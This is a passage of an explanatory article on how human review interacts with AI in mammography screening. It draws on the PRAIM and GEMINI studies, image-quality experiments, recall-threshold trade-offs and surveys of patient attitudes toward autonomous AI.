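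*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study known as PRAIM, reports what happened when readers and the AI disagreed. Readers referred for joint review 8,032 examinations that the AI had classed as normal, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. In 1,077 other cases, a reader accepted the AI's warning about a mammogram, and 204 of those women had cancer. These figures can't show whether the readers or the AI were more accurate, because readers decided which warnings to accept. But the 20 cancers show that a reader's suspicion can be worth investigating even when the AI is nearly always right to call a scan normal.

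Giving the expert the final say can make the result less accurate than the AI's alone. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an article in *JAMA* by Emanuel and colleagues, which cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one study of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians who used it had a median of 76%.

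The evidence for autonomous medical AI is weaker than these figures suggest. Most of it comes from written cases and simulations, and the models tested are out of date. Two of the article's four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. Radiology is an exception, according to the article, and combining AI with a doctor is better there because AI alone hasn't reliably outperformed radiologists. Still, the results give hospitals a reason to measure how accurate the AI and the doctor are together instead of assuming that the doctor's supervision improves accuracy.

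### Checks that don't require a better diagnosis

People can notice that an AI has the wrong patient's scan even if it diagnoses better than they do. They can compare the name on the image with the name on the request, see that the patient is a child when the AI was designed for adults, or find that a third of the day's mammograms never reached the AI. These checks require knowing only what the AI was designed for and what it should have received, and software can do some of them.

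Image quality is another example. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers simulated common faults, such as blurring and poor contrast, on 80 mammograms. Thirteen expert radiologists and two commercial AI systems read the images. When quality fell from acceptable to unacceptable, the radiologists' AUC stayed at 0.76, while one AI's fell from 0.68 to 0.61 and the other's from 0.91 to 0.87.

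According to AuntMinnieEurope's figures, the better AI was still more accurate than the radiologists on the poor images, so handing those images to a radiologist would have been a mistake. It would be more useful to notice the fault and retake the image. The experiment was small and half the mammograms showed cancer, so the exact figures may not apply to screening.

### Deciding how many false alarms are acceptable

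Greater accuracy doesn't settle how an AI should be used, including what threshold to set. For example, GEMINI ran its extra review of flagged women at one threshold and calculated what would have happened at a stricter one.

| | Threshold used | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews by senior readers | 1,345 | 896 |
| Extra women recalled | 55 | 45 |
| Extra cancers found | 11 | 10 |

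The lower threshold found one more cancer, but it required 449 more reviews and led to the recall of nine more women who didn't have cancer. Whether that is worthwhile is a value judgment. Doctors can estimate how much harm a late diagnosis does and what else the senior readers could do with their time, but knowing more about mammograms doesn't entitle them to decide alone how much each consequence should count.

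The GEMINI study compared 17 ways of using the same AI. The main one would find 10.4% more cancers than routine reading and reduce the number of readings by up to 31%. Another would reduce readings by 44% but miss one cancer that routine reading had found. A programme with a severe shortage of radiologists might reasonably prefer the second if the alternative were long delays for everyone.

Patients may also want a person involved for reasons other than accuracy. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously. Evidence of greater accuracy might change some minds. Others may want a named person to be responsible for the diagnosis. Nash and colleagues note that there is still no established framework for who is accountable when an autonomous AI makes a mistake.
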